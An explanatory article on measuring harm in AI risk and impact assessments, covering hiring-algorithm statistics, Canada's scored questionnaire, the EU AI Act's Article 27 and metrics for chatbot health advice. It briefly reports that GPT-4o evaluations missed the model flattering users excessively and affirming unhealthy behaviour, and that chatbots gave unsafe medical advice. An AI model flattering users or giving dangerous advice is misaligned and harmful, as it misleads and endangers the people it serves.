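# How AI risk and impact assessments measure harm

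## What it means to measure harm from an AI system

AI risk and impact assessments are structured studies of what an AI system does or could do to people. Companies run them before releasing a model, public bodies before adopting a system, and outside researchers on products already in use. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, such assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Most of the methods come from older fields, mainly reactor safety, clinical trials and employment law.

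A hypothetical employer uses a program to screen résumés. Over a year, 1,000 people from group A and 400 from group B apply. The program forwards 500 of the group A applicants (50%) and 140 of the group B applicants (35%) to a recruiter. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. US regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a reason to look closer.

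These figures don't establish whether the program harmed anyone, although they look bad, because they don't show what would have happened without it to the 260 people in group B whom it rejected. A recruiter might have rejected them too. Recruiters may also review the rejected applications anyway, or perhaps none of the 260 would have got the job.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

A hazard is a property of a system, or of how people use it, that could lead to harm. Here, the hazard is the program's tendency to score group B lower. Exposure is the amount of use over which an assessor counts harms, here 400 screening decisions a year on group B. Harm is an outcome that leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, such as a lost job. If the employer switches the program off, the tendency remains in the software, but exposure and harm both fall to zero.

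Risk covers what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses an ocean crossing to show how risk differs from hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on an ocean liner.

Writing on AI often confuses a source of risk with the risk itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that most published estimates of AI risk measure only what models are capable of. A capability is a source of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk calculation, and the output should be in units of harm and likelihood. A bias score is also an input. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) lists biased text from a language model as a hazard, then rates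 its severity and likelihood separately.

Kaplan and Garrick define risk through three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario gets a description *s*, a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

For the résumé program, one line of the list might be an applicant who misses an interview and finds other work within weeks. Another might be an applicant who is screened by the same vendor's software everywhere they apply and stays unemployed for a year. The second case is plausible. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" from all ten.

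No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of reactor safety studies stressed this. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding an entry to the list for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, with its own probability. They also pointed out that the alternatives to building a reactor, including doing nothing, need a risk analysis too, and that it would be incomplete in the same way.

To get a single number from the list, an assessor multiplies along each line and adds up the results. For one kind of event:

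$$\text{expected harm} = \text{frequency} \times \text{probability} \times \text{magnitude}$$

Frequency is how many occasions for harm arise in a period, probability is the chance that one occasion ends in harm, and magnitude is the size of that harm. Suppose recruiters working without the program would have forwarded 45% of group B, which is 10 percentage points more than the program forwards. Suppose also that one interview in ten leads to a job, and that an applicant who misses a job spends three extra months out of work. The chance that a screening decision loses someone a job is then 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. With 400 decisions a year, expected harm is 400 × 0.01 × 3, or 12 months of lost work per year. The result is a yearly rate because frequency is counted per year. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* similarly multiplies a probability per year by a loss in euros to get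 a risk in euros per year.

Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" was misleading because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. A total of twelve months of lost work might be four people losing three months each, or one person losing a year. Kaplan and Garrick preferred the whole curve, which gives the probability that damage will exceed each possible level. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average may be enough for someone who cares about average losses but not for someone who gives extra weight to the extremes. The average probably leaves out little that matters in résumé screening, but it would leave out most of what matters in an AI-assisted biological attack.

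The same event can also harm some people more than others. Losing an interview can do much more harm to an applicant facing eviction than to one with savings. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) expresses risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only means that the three interact.

### Worse off than what?

The 12 months came from an assumption about what recruiters would have done. Any claim of harm needs a counterfactual like this one, about what would have happened to the same people if nobody had used the system. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states the usual philosophical view that a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) expresses this idea mathematically using causal models, and shows that any definition of harm based only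 on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some cases. For example, a patient who is still ill after treatment may have escaped something worse.

Nobody ever sees both outcomes for one person. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a randomised trial therefore shows the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, but not which patients would have done better under the other one. The résumé program has the same problem. It forwards 35% of group B where recruiters would have forwarded 45%, a net loss of 40 interviews, but these percentages don't show how many people lost an interview because of the program. If the recruiters would also have picked everyone the program picks, exactly 40 people lose an interview. If the program and the recruiters pick entirely different people, 180 people lose an interview and 140 others gain one.

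Software offers a partial way around this problem because anyone with access can rerun it. Bommasani and colleagues ran pymetrics's models on applicants for positions they had never applied to, and found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. The reruns show what the models would have recommended, but not whether the applicants would have gotten the jobs.

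Measuring harm also requires a baseline, the level of harm without the AI system, which depends on what would replace the system. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so the alternative to the software might be a lottery or a first-come rule rather than a careful recruiter. In the invented example, if recruiters would have forwarded only 30% of group B, the program has gained that group 20 interviews, even though the program's impact ratio is still 0.70.

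This happens with real data. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters search a CV database and contact promising candidates. They divided women's chance of selection by men's:

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's recommendations | 0.813 |
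| The AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, then searched for themselves | 0.854 |

Compared with recruiters alone, the AI alone makes outcomes worse for women, but the AI as recruiters actually used it makes them better. The improvement is less certain than the harm because recruiters chose job by job whether to open the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it looked. Some of the gain may therefore come from which jobs they chose. The 0.699 figure covers all the jobs, but it is for the AI alone, and nobody used the AI that way.

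The baseline can also be an older tool. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses past applications to a Fortune 500 firm to compare its human screeners with two algorithms. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the screeners chose to interview. A standard algorithm, which favours applicants who resemble past successes, would have lowered that share to 4.2%. An algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants whose success is harder to predict would have raised it to 24.3%. A return to human screening would therefore look like a remedy or a serious harm depending on which algorithm the firm was already using.

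Sawant and Stensrud found something stranger, which is that a chain of comparisons can loop. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep the latent infection.
- On strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop an extensively drug-resistant infection.
- On weak antibiotics, a sixth recover without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant infection.

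Strong antibiotics turn out better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics turn out better than strong ones for at least half. Yet leaving patients untreated turns out better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. Similarly, a company that compares each version of a tool only with the previous one could, in principle, pass every check and still end up with a tool that leaves most people worse off than if they had no tool.

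Their remedy is to score each outcome and compare the options' average scores, which cannot produce a circular ranking. On their six-point scale, all three options average 3.5, so they tie. Scoring requires someone to decide how much worse death is than a resistant infection. Richens and colleagues would object to this remedy, because choosing by average effects led to needlessly harmful doses in their drug-dosing example. For most AI assessments, the data can support only averages, since counting individual harms usually requires assumptions that no experiment can check.

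### Evaluations, audits and assessments

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that different fields use "audit" and "assessment" interchangeably. It therefore helps to sort these studies by the question each one answers rather than by name.

| Study | Question | For the résumé program |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can the system do under test conditions? | Can it infer an applicant's ethnicity from a résumé? |
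| Audit | Does the system behave as its developer claims, or as the law requires? | Was last year's impact ratio at least 0.8? |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? | How many qualified people might lose a job, and with what probability? |
| Impact assessment | How does the system affect people and institutions? | Does group B get fewer jobs than it would without the program? |

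Risk assessments, impact assessments and audits overlap. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, treats risk assessment as a type of impact assessment. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises its scheme as a risk assessment before launch and an "impact evaluation" after. An audit usually takes place once a system is in use, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) says an audit can be part of a larger risk or impact assessment.

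A measurement that answers one question about harm does not answer another. Singapore AISI points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system can do. It cites OpenAI's April 2025 evaluations of GPT-4o, which reportedly missed that the model flattered users excessively and affirmed some of them in unhealthy behaviour. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, makes a similar distinction between how a hiring tool behaves and what the whole hiring process produces. At Jobindex, the figure was 0.699 for the tool and 0.854 for the whole process.

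### Rates, intervals, significance and power

A rate is a count divided by the exposure that produced it, and the choice of denominator can change the finding. Across all 4.2 million applications in the pymetrics data, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.90, high enough to pass the test for adverse impact. But when Bommasani and colleagues measured discrimination job by job, as US guidelines do, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions.

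A year of applications is also only a sample, and another year would give somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 samples out of 100. For the invented employer, the gap between the groups is 15 percentage points, with an interval from about 9 to 21. If the program instead forwarded 25 of 50 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B, the rates would be the same, but the interval would run from about −10 to 40, so group B might actually be forwarded at a higher rate than group A.

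A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large when no true difference exists. "Rarely" conventionally means less than 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues use a z-test, which divides the gap by the variation to expect from chance:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here *s* is a group's selection rate, *n* is its number of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant. The large sample gives a *z* of 5.1, and the small one gives 1.1.

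Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. With those 70 applicants and a true gap of 15 points, the test would detect the gap about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" from a sample that small offers almost no reassurance.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. The pymetrics data include roughly 102,000 Hispanic and 480,000 White applicants, with selection rates of 56.8% and 58.3%. The difference gives a *z* of nearly 9, but the impact ratio is 0.97. This is why the US standard includes practical significance (a ratio under 0.8) as well as statistical significance.

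### Four claims that people confuse

People who argue over whether an AI system is harmful are often defending different claims. One is that a hazard exists. An assessor could show this by running the résumé program on old applications before any employer uses it.

A separate claim is that harm is actually occurring, with qualified people in group B losing work they would otherwise have had. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls potential dangers "AI hazards" and actual harms "AI incidents". Evidence of actual harm is hard to get. Jobindex does not know whether companies hire the people its recruiters contact, so Kaya and Bogers can show who gets a message but not who gets a job. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable when each position has thousands of applicants, but it is still only one stage of hiring. A metric that covers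 only an early stage can miss the harm entirely if people in group B get interviews but no offers.

Even when harm is clear, the system may not have caused it. Recruiters might be discriminating after the program has run. Or group B might apply mostly in months with few vacancies, which would make timing a confounder, something that affects both who encounters the system and what happens to them. The pymetrics study is strong evidence of unequal recommendations at scale, but it has no human baseline for the same positions, so it cannot show whether Black applicants would have done better without the software.

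Finally, someone may claim that the harm is large enough to matter. Statistics alone cannot settle this, because it depends on a threshold that people have chosen. The 0.8 ratio is one such threshold, but Kaya and Bogers use it only for illustration, since it comes from US practice and may not suit Europe. People can also make this claim before they have evidence for the others. For example, Singapore AISI warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Assessors need to measure harms like this before they happen, so they have to estimate both the damage and the AI's share in it from a risk model, which is a chain of events with a probability or quantity attached to each step.

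## Setting the scope: impact assessment procedures step by step

An assessment can find only the harms that fall inside its scope. Before measuring harm, someone has to decide what counts as the system, which people to consider and which outcomes to look for. These choices can reverse the finding. At Jobindex, the AI looked harmful to women when assessed on its own, but not when assessed as recruiters used it.

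### From description to decision

Suppose a public employer is considering buying the résumé program from the earlier example. The employer first describes the program's inputs and outputs, who acts on the results, and how recruiters handle applications now. Current practice is the baseline, and it is much easier to record before the program is introduced than to reconstruct afterwards.

Next, the employer lists the people affected. These include applicants from groups A and B, the recruiters whose work will change, and perhaps people who never apply because the online form doesn't work with their screen reader. For each group, the employer writes down what could go wrong, such as a lost job, a long wait, a leak of personal data or a rejection with no reason given. This list of harms limits the rest of the assessment, because nobody will choose a metric for a harm that isn't on it.

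The employer then rates each possible harm for severity and likelihood and plans mitigations, such as having a recruiter read a random tenth of the rejected résumés. Someone with the authority to stop the purchase decides whether to go ahead. The employer publishes the assessment and repeats it whenever the program or its use changes.

Procedures differ in what they add to this sequence. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* begin with screening, using a list of systems that always need an assessment and a list of those that never do. An early proposal for public agencies by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) included a review before an agency buys a system, followed by a period for public comment and another in which people could challenge the agency.

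### Canada's scored questionnaire

In Canada, a directive in effect since April 2019 requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them, and the assessment expresses its result as a number. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later extended the directive to internal decisions such as hiring, so it would cover the résumé program if a federal department used it.

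The assessment is an online questionnaire. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and each answer carries points. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) reports that officials set the points by judging how much a question matters relative to the others. The table shows the maximum score for each risk area, with invented scores for the résumé program.

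| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Résumé program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 91 |

Suppose the department also earns 62 of the 77 points available for mitigation. A department that reaches 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its raw score, and one that falls short gets nothing off:

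$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} 0.85 \times \text{raw score} & \text{if mitigation score} \ge 0.8 \times 77 \\ \text{raw score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so 62 points are just enough. The current score is 0.85 × 91, or 77.35, which is 45.8% of the maximum of 169. Scores up to 25% are in Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% in Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% in Level III (high), and higher scores in Level IV (very high). The résumé program is therefore in Level II.

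With 61 mitigation points, the program would have kept its raw score of 91, or 53.8%, and landed in Level III. That one point changes which requirements apply. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Level III, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. At Level II, the program could reject applicants with no human involved and would need no special approval. The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is near a boundary. A raw score of 70%, for example, would fall to 59.5% and stay in Level III.

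Officials fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, before the program has screened anyone, and again just before launch, so none of the 91 points came from observing what happened to an applicant. Most of the answers would be the same if the program's impact ratio were 1.00 instead of 0.70, because the program would still use personal information and affect people's income. The data section can also add more points (55) than the impact section (52).

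The instructions tell officials who don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, a department can therefore get a lower risk score by knowing less about its own system.

Completed forms show that an answer can add to the score without a stated reason. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project to reduce a backlog of employment insurance claims include 4 points for using personal information and 2 for using it in decisions about the same people. For one question about the effects of the decision, the department chose "Little to no impact", which added 1 point, and wrote "N.A" in the space for its reasons. Under an older version of the questionnaire, the Government of Canada's results for another employment insurance system gave a raw score of 30 and put the system in Level I, so it needed no peer review.

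The mitigation score has a similar weakness. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) objects that the score's questions only establish whether a department has documented processes for handling unexpected impacts. A department could therefore earn the points for a documented process that doesn't work.

The score makes more sense as a way to sort systems by the safeguards they need. Departments must decide which safeguards to build before they have any outcomes to study, and they can use the questionnaire to do that. The directive separately requires them to test for bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. Evidence of actual harm would have to come from that testing and monitoring, and a department that reports "Level II" as its finding about harm has skipped that work.

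### Instruments without a score

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. The organisation must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The details about duration, frequency and affected groups could help estimate exposure, but Article 27 does not require anyone to calculate a rate or an expected harm.

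The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The Act classes AI tools that screen job applicants as high-risk, but a private retailer that bought the résumé program would not need an Article 27 assessment, while a city council would.

Nobody has to complete an Article 27 assessment yet. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The December 2027 date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and so to Article 27. The August 2028 date applies to AI built into products that already have their own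 safety rules. Until Article 27 applies, the closest European practice is in the older data protection assessments under the GDPR and systemic risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, both of which Chiara and Galli compare with Article 27.

ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published jointly by two international standards bodies on 28 May 2025, takes a looser approach. It is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, and it has no points system. It covers foreseeable as well as intended uses of a system, and effects on society as well as on individuals and groups. ISO/IEC recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after release.

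Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) is for city agencies without a large technical team. Data & Society, a US research institute, wrote it with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, after 18 months of pilots. The agency first identifies community organisations that represent the people a system is likely to affect. It then holds two sessions with each group: an introduction to AI and a discussion of about an hour on the group's hopes and concerns about the system. Staff analyse the notes and write a report. The toolkit also lists what an agency needs, including interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a payment to each community organisation.

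Data & Society recommends starting the assessment while the agency is still defining the problem, because the agency can still choose a different system or none at all. It also says the process does not quantify the changes a system brings about. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) calls the work "impact engagement" instead of "impact assessment".

| Instrument | Who has to use it | What it produces | Who sees the result |
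|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments | A score, a level and a list of required safeguards | The public, on a government website |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies, from December 2027 | A written description of risks and safeguards | A national market surveillance authority |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | A documented assessment | Whoever the organisation chooses |
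| Data & Society toolkit | Nobody | A report on what affected people said | The participants and, ideally, the public |

The instruments also give affected people very different roles. Article 27 requires an organisation to list them but not to consult them. In Canada, consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and consulting colleagues in government can count towards it. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 points (87%) and get the full deduction.

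Consulting people can reveal effects of a system that its buyers don't know about. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that its pilots exposed flawed assumptions and helped agencies anticipate failures. In the résumé example, applicants might explain that when people are rejected instantly at midnight, they conclude that no human read their application and stop applying. The employer could then measure how many rejected applicants apply again. It couldn't estimate that number from the discussion, because the people who come to an evening session are not a random sample of applicants.

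### How impacts drift away from harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that institutions construct "impacts". A harm is something a person suffers in particular circumstances, whereas an impact is a standardised quantity that an institution has agreed to record so that it can act on it. The impact serves as a proxy for the harm and may not match it.

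AI impact assessments are modelled on environmental assessments. An environmental assessor estimates how much pollution a river will contain with and without a project, and reports the difference. The report doesn't cover the illness of someone who drinks from the river. Linking the pollution to that illness takes a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater and a clinician who knows what it does to the body. Even a carefully set limit can be wrong. Researchers later found that lead exposure once considered permissible had damaged children's cognition and behaviour.

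Metcalf and colleagues expect algorithmic assessments to drift towards the harms that are easiest to count. Researchers have good metrics for differences between legally protected groups, and companies want to limit their legal liability, so assessments tend to cover those differences and leave out other harms. The drift is worse when a company judges its own assessment, because it can gradually decide for itself what the rules mean.

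They also describe a circular problem that they call the "assessor's regress". Assessors do an assessment to find harms, but to judge whether it was good enough, they need to know whether it found the harms, which requires another assessment. More data will not solve this, because data only covers outcomes that somebody thought to record. Their proposed solution is agreement among regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities, with someone able to demand changes to the system.

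The starkest case Metcalf and colleagues discuss is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018, after about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, Facebook worked with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. The report followed the standard human rights categories. Under the right to security, for example, it listed the risk that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with helpful things Facebook had done or could do, and never mentioned the refugee crisis.

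A Canadian case involving a scored form supports the argument. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the immigration department's published assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications with Reddit discussions among applicants. Applicants described the waiting and uncertainty as a burden in itself, and Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment does not adequately capture it. Reddit users are self-selected, so the study can't show how common the burden is. It also can't show that the sorting system caused the burden, because some applicants might have waited longer without the system. But the study identifies an outcome that the department could measure and that its form largely omits.

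These cases show that an assessment can miss serious harm while following its own rules, but not how often this happens, because Metcalf and colleagues chose prominent examples to illustrate the problem.

### The case for standard forms

Standard forms are usually defended as better than the realistic alternative, in which every organisation designs its own assessment method. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) point out that there is no agreement on what makes an assessment high-quality, and that without adequate norms developers may put their own interests first. A fixed template leaves them less room to do so. They cite a review of 38 assessment methods by Stahl and colleagues, which found little coherence among them. Without a common method, a regulator cannot tell whether one system looks safer than another because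 it is safer or because its assessor left more out.

A questionnaire can also be cheaper than a study of outcomes. A large environmental assessment may employ biologists, archaeologists and chemists. Canada's questionnaire is free, and a department can complete it without commissioning new research, although the government recommends a team with mixed expertise. Without a questionnaire, a city that can't afford a study of outcomes might not do an assessment at all.

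Assessments are hard to compare even when they use a single form. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) revised the wording again. A raw score of 30 from an old form is therefore not equivalent to a 30 today. There is a strong argument for using standard forms to ask everyone the same questions, but a much weaker one for adding up the answers, because the total depends on weights that officials chose and later changed.

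### Whether completed assessments change systems

The best-documented case is in San José, California, where the people who ran the assessment have criticized their own work. In July 2023, the city council told staff to test whether cameras could help enforce parking rules. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society was already running sessions with residents when *The Guardian* reported on the pilot on its front page. Residents had worried that the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

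The city then dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the project and turned it towards road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the sessions. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) mostly credit the newspaper with getting the city to act. The assessment may have influenced the choice of road safety, but nobody can separate its effect from the newspaper's in a single city that faced both at once. The same problem arises in Myanmar, where Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to the military after the human rights assessment but was also under heavy public pressure.

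Evidence about outside audits is somewhat better because it includes a comparison group. Metcalf and colleagues describe a follow-up to Gender Shades, an audit that found commercial facial analysis systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini compared the systems in that audit with others and found significantly less bias in the audited ones. The audited systems were not chosen at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

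Young and Kneese conclude that assessments rarely contain anything that compels an organisation to act. They recommend reporting directly to senior decision-makers, holding sessions in public and working with journalists. They also value the delay an assessment causes, because it gives staff time to hear from residents before the project is too far along to change.

Publishing an assessment can also help people outside the organisation, even if the system stays the same. Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, told her that the immigration department's assessments are his main public source on the systems that affect his clients. The assessment of a tool that sorts applications to a youth work programme came with an unexpected extra document on gender and age. Tao and other lawyers learned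 from that document that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

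## Choosing a metric that stands for the harm

After listing the possible harms, an assessor has to decide what to count for each one. Most harms are hard to observe directly, so the assessor usually counts something easier to observe as a stand-in. This works only if the stand-in rises and falls with the harm.

### From a harm to a number

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, borrow a chain of terms from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts. A criterion is the standard for judging whether the attribute is acceptable. An attribute that fails its criterion is a sign of a hazard, which may lead to harm. To choose a metric, an assessor starts from the harm and works back through the chain.

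Unsafe medical advice from a chatbot is a good example. In October 2026, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. The woman had died after tapering off her medication, as Tanatarova (2026) reports in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*.

| Step | For medical advice from a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone gets sicker or dies after following the advice |
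| Hazard | The chatbot gives advice that is dangerous to follow |
| Attribute | How safe its answers are, from 1 (most dangerous) to 7 |
| Criterion | A score of 3 or lower is "high-risk" |
| Number | 21.5% of health conversations in India are high-risk |

The last three rows come from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026). They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each answer based on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and whether the answer included safeguards such as a warning. Each conversation got the score of its worst answer.

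The 21.5% figure measures a hazard. Anyone who reads it as a rate of harm assumes that Gemini recognises dangerous advice, that people follow the advice, and that following it leaves them worse off. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't claim that the figure is a rate of harm. They had no data on anyone's health, and they describe the scores as measures of risk.

### Unsafe answers, actions and injuries

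An assessor could measure this harm at three points: when the chatbot answers, when the user acts, or when someone gets hurt.

The share of answers rated unsafe is the easiest metric to get, because a developer can measure it before release. But it varies a lot with the questions and the raters. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

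Wu and colleagues also included a baseline in which the doctor did nothing in each case. The potential for severe harm was 37%, so even the worst model was safer than inaction. This comparison probably doesn't apply to the public, because these patients already had a doctor who was concerned enough to consult a specialist. Many people who ask a chatbot about a cough would be fine if they did nothing.

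The share of users who act on the advice is a closer measure of the harm, because advice can't injure anyone if nobody follows it. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a survey of 5,660 US adults. Among those who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days, 14% said it led them not to see a healthcare provider they otherwise would have seen. These respondents were estimating what they would have done without AI, and they may be wrong.

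Acting on advice isn't a harm in itself, since some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary. Chatbots also send people to doctors. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% of participants had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, but 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion* describes a chatbot that told a teenager to go to an emergency department. He had testicular torsion, which surgeons need to treat within about six hours.

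Multiplying the two metrics does not give a reliable estimate of how many users skip a visit because of an unsafe answer. If a fifth of answers are unsafe and 14% of users skip a visit, the result is 2.8%, but the figures come from different countries, one counts answers while the other counts users, and nobody knows how much the two groups overlap. The true figure could be close to zero if people mostly skip visits after sensible reassurance, or close to 14% if the unsafe answers are mainly the ones that tell sick people to stay at home.

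Injuries per million users would be the best metric, but nobody has a count of the injuries. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* found a lack of direct evidence on how often wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, hospitalization or death. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of over 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. The tiny rate produced by dividing the known lawsuits by 230 million would mostly reflect how often people sue. Even a complete count of injuries would need a baseline, because people also hurt themselves by following search results or advice from friends. It would also leave out anyone a chatbot had helped.

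Before release, an assessor has little choice but to use unsafe answers as the metric. A company that still reports only unsafe answers after release has chosen not to measure anything closer to the harm.

### What 791 published measures count

Rismani and colleagues studied what researchers measure when they assess the ethics of AI systems. They searched computing papers, mostly published between 2017 and August 2023, and found 791 measures in 257 of them. For each measure, they recorded the ethical principle behind it, the part of the system it applies to, the attribute, any stated criterion, the hazard and the main type of harm. Two researchers coded the first 100 separately and compared their answers, then coded the rest together.

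Four principles account for about 90% of the measures: fairness (46.4%), transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). Most measures apply to the model (57.3%) or its outputs (42.6%), and only a quarter to how people interact with the outputs. Some measures count under more than one heading. Each measure has only one main type of harm:

| Type of harm | Share of measures | A typical attribute |
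|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal: lost privacy, control or well-being | 29.2% | How much private data an attacker can extract |
| Social system: lost information, environmental damage | 25.9% | How well an explanation matches what the model does |
| Allocative: lost opportunities or resources | 25.0% | The gap between groups in favourable decisions |
| Representational: stereotyping or erasing a group | 13.1% | Stereotyped associations inside a model |
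| Quality of service: a system that works worse for some groups | 6.7% | The gap between groups in accuracy |

Measures of dignity, solidarity and responsibility are rare. Rismani and colleagues found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, or for cultural, political and socio-economic harm to society. Almost no measures follow a system over time, apart from a few that track energy use and emissions.

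The link between a harm and the metric used to measure it is usually incomplete. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, so anyone who uses the others has to decide what counts as a bad score. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

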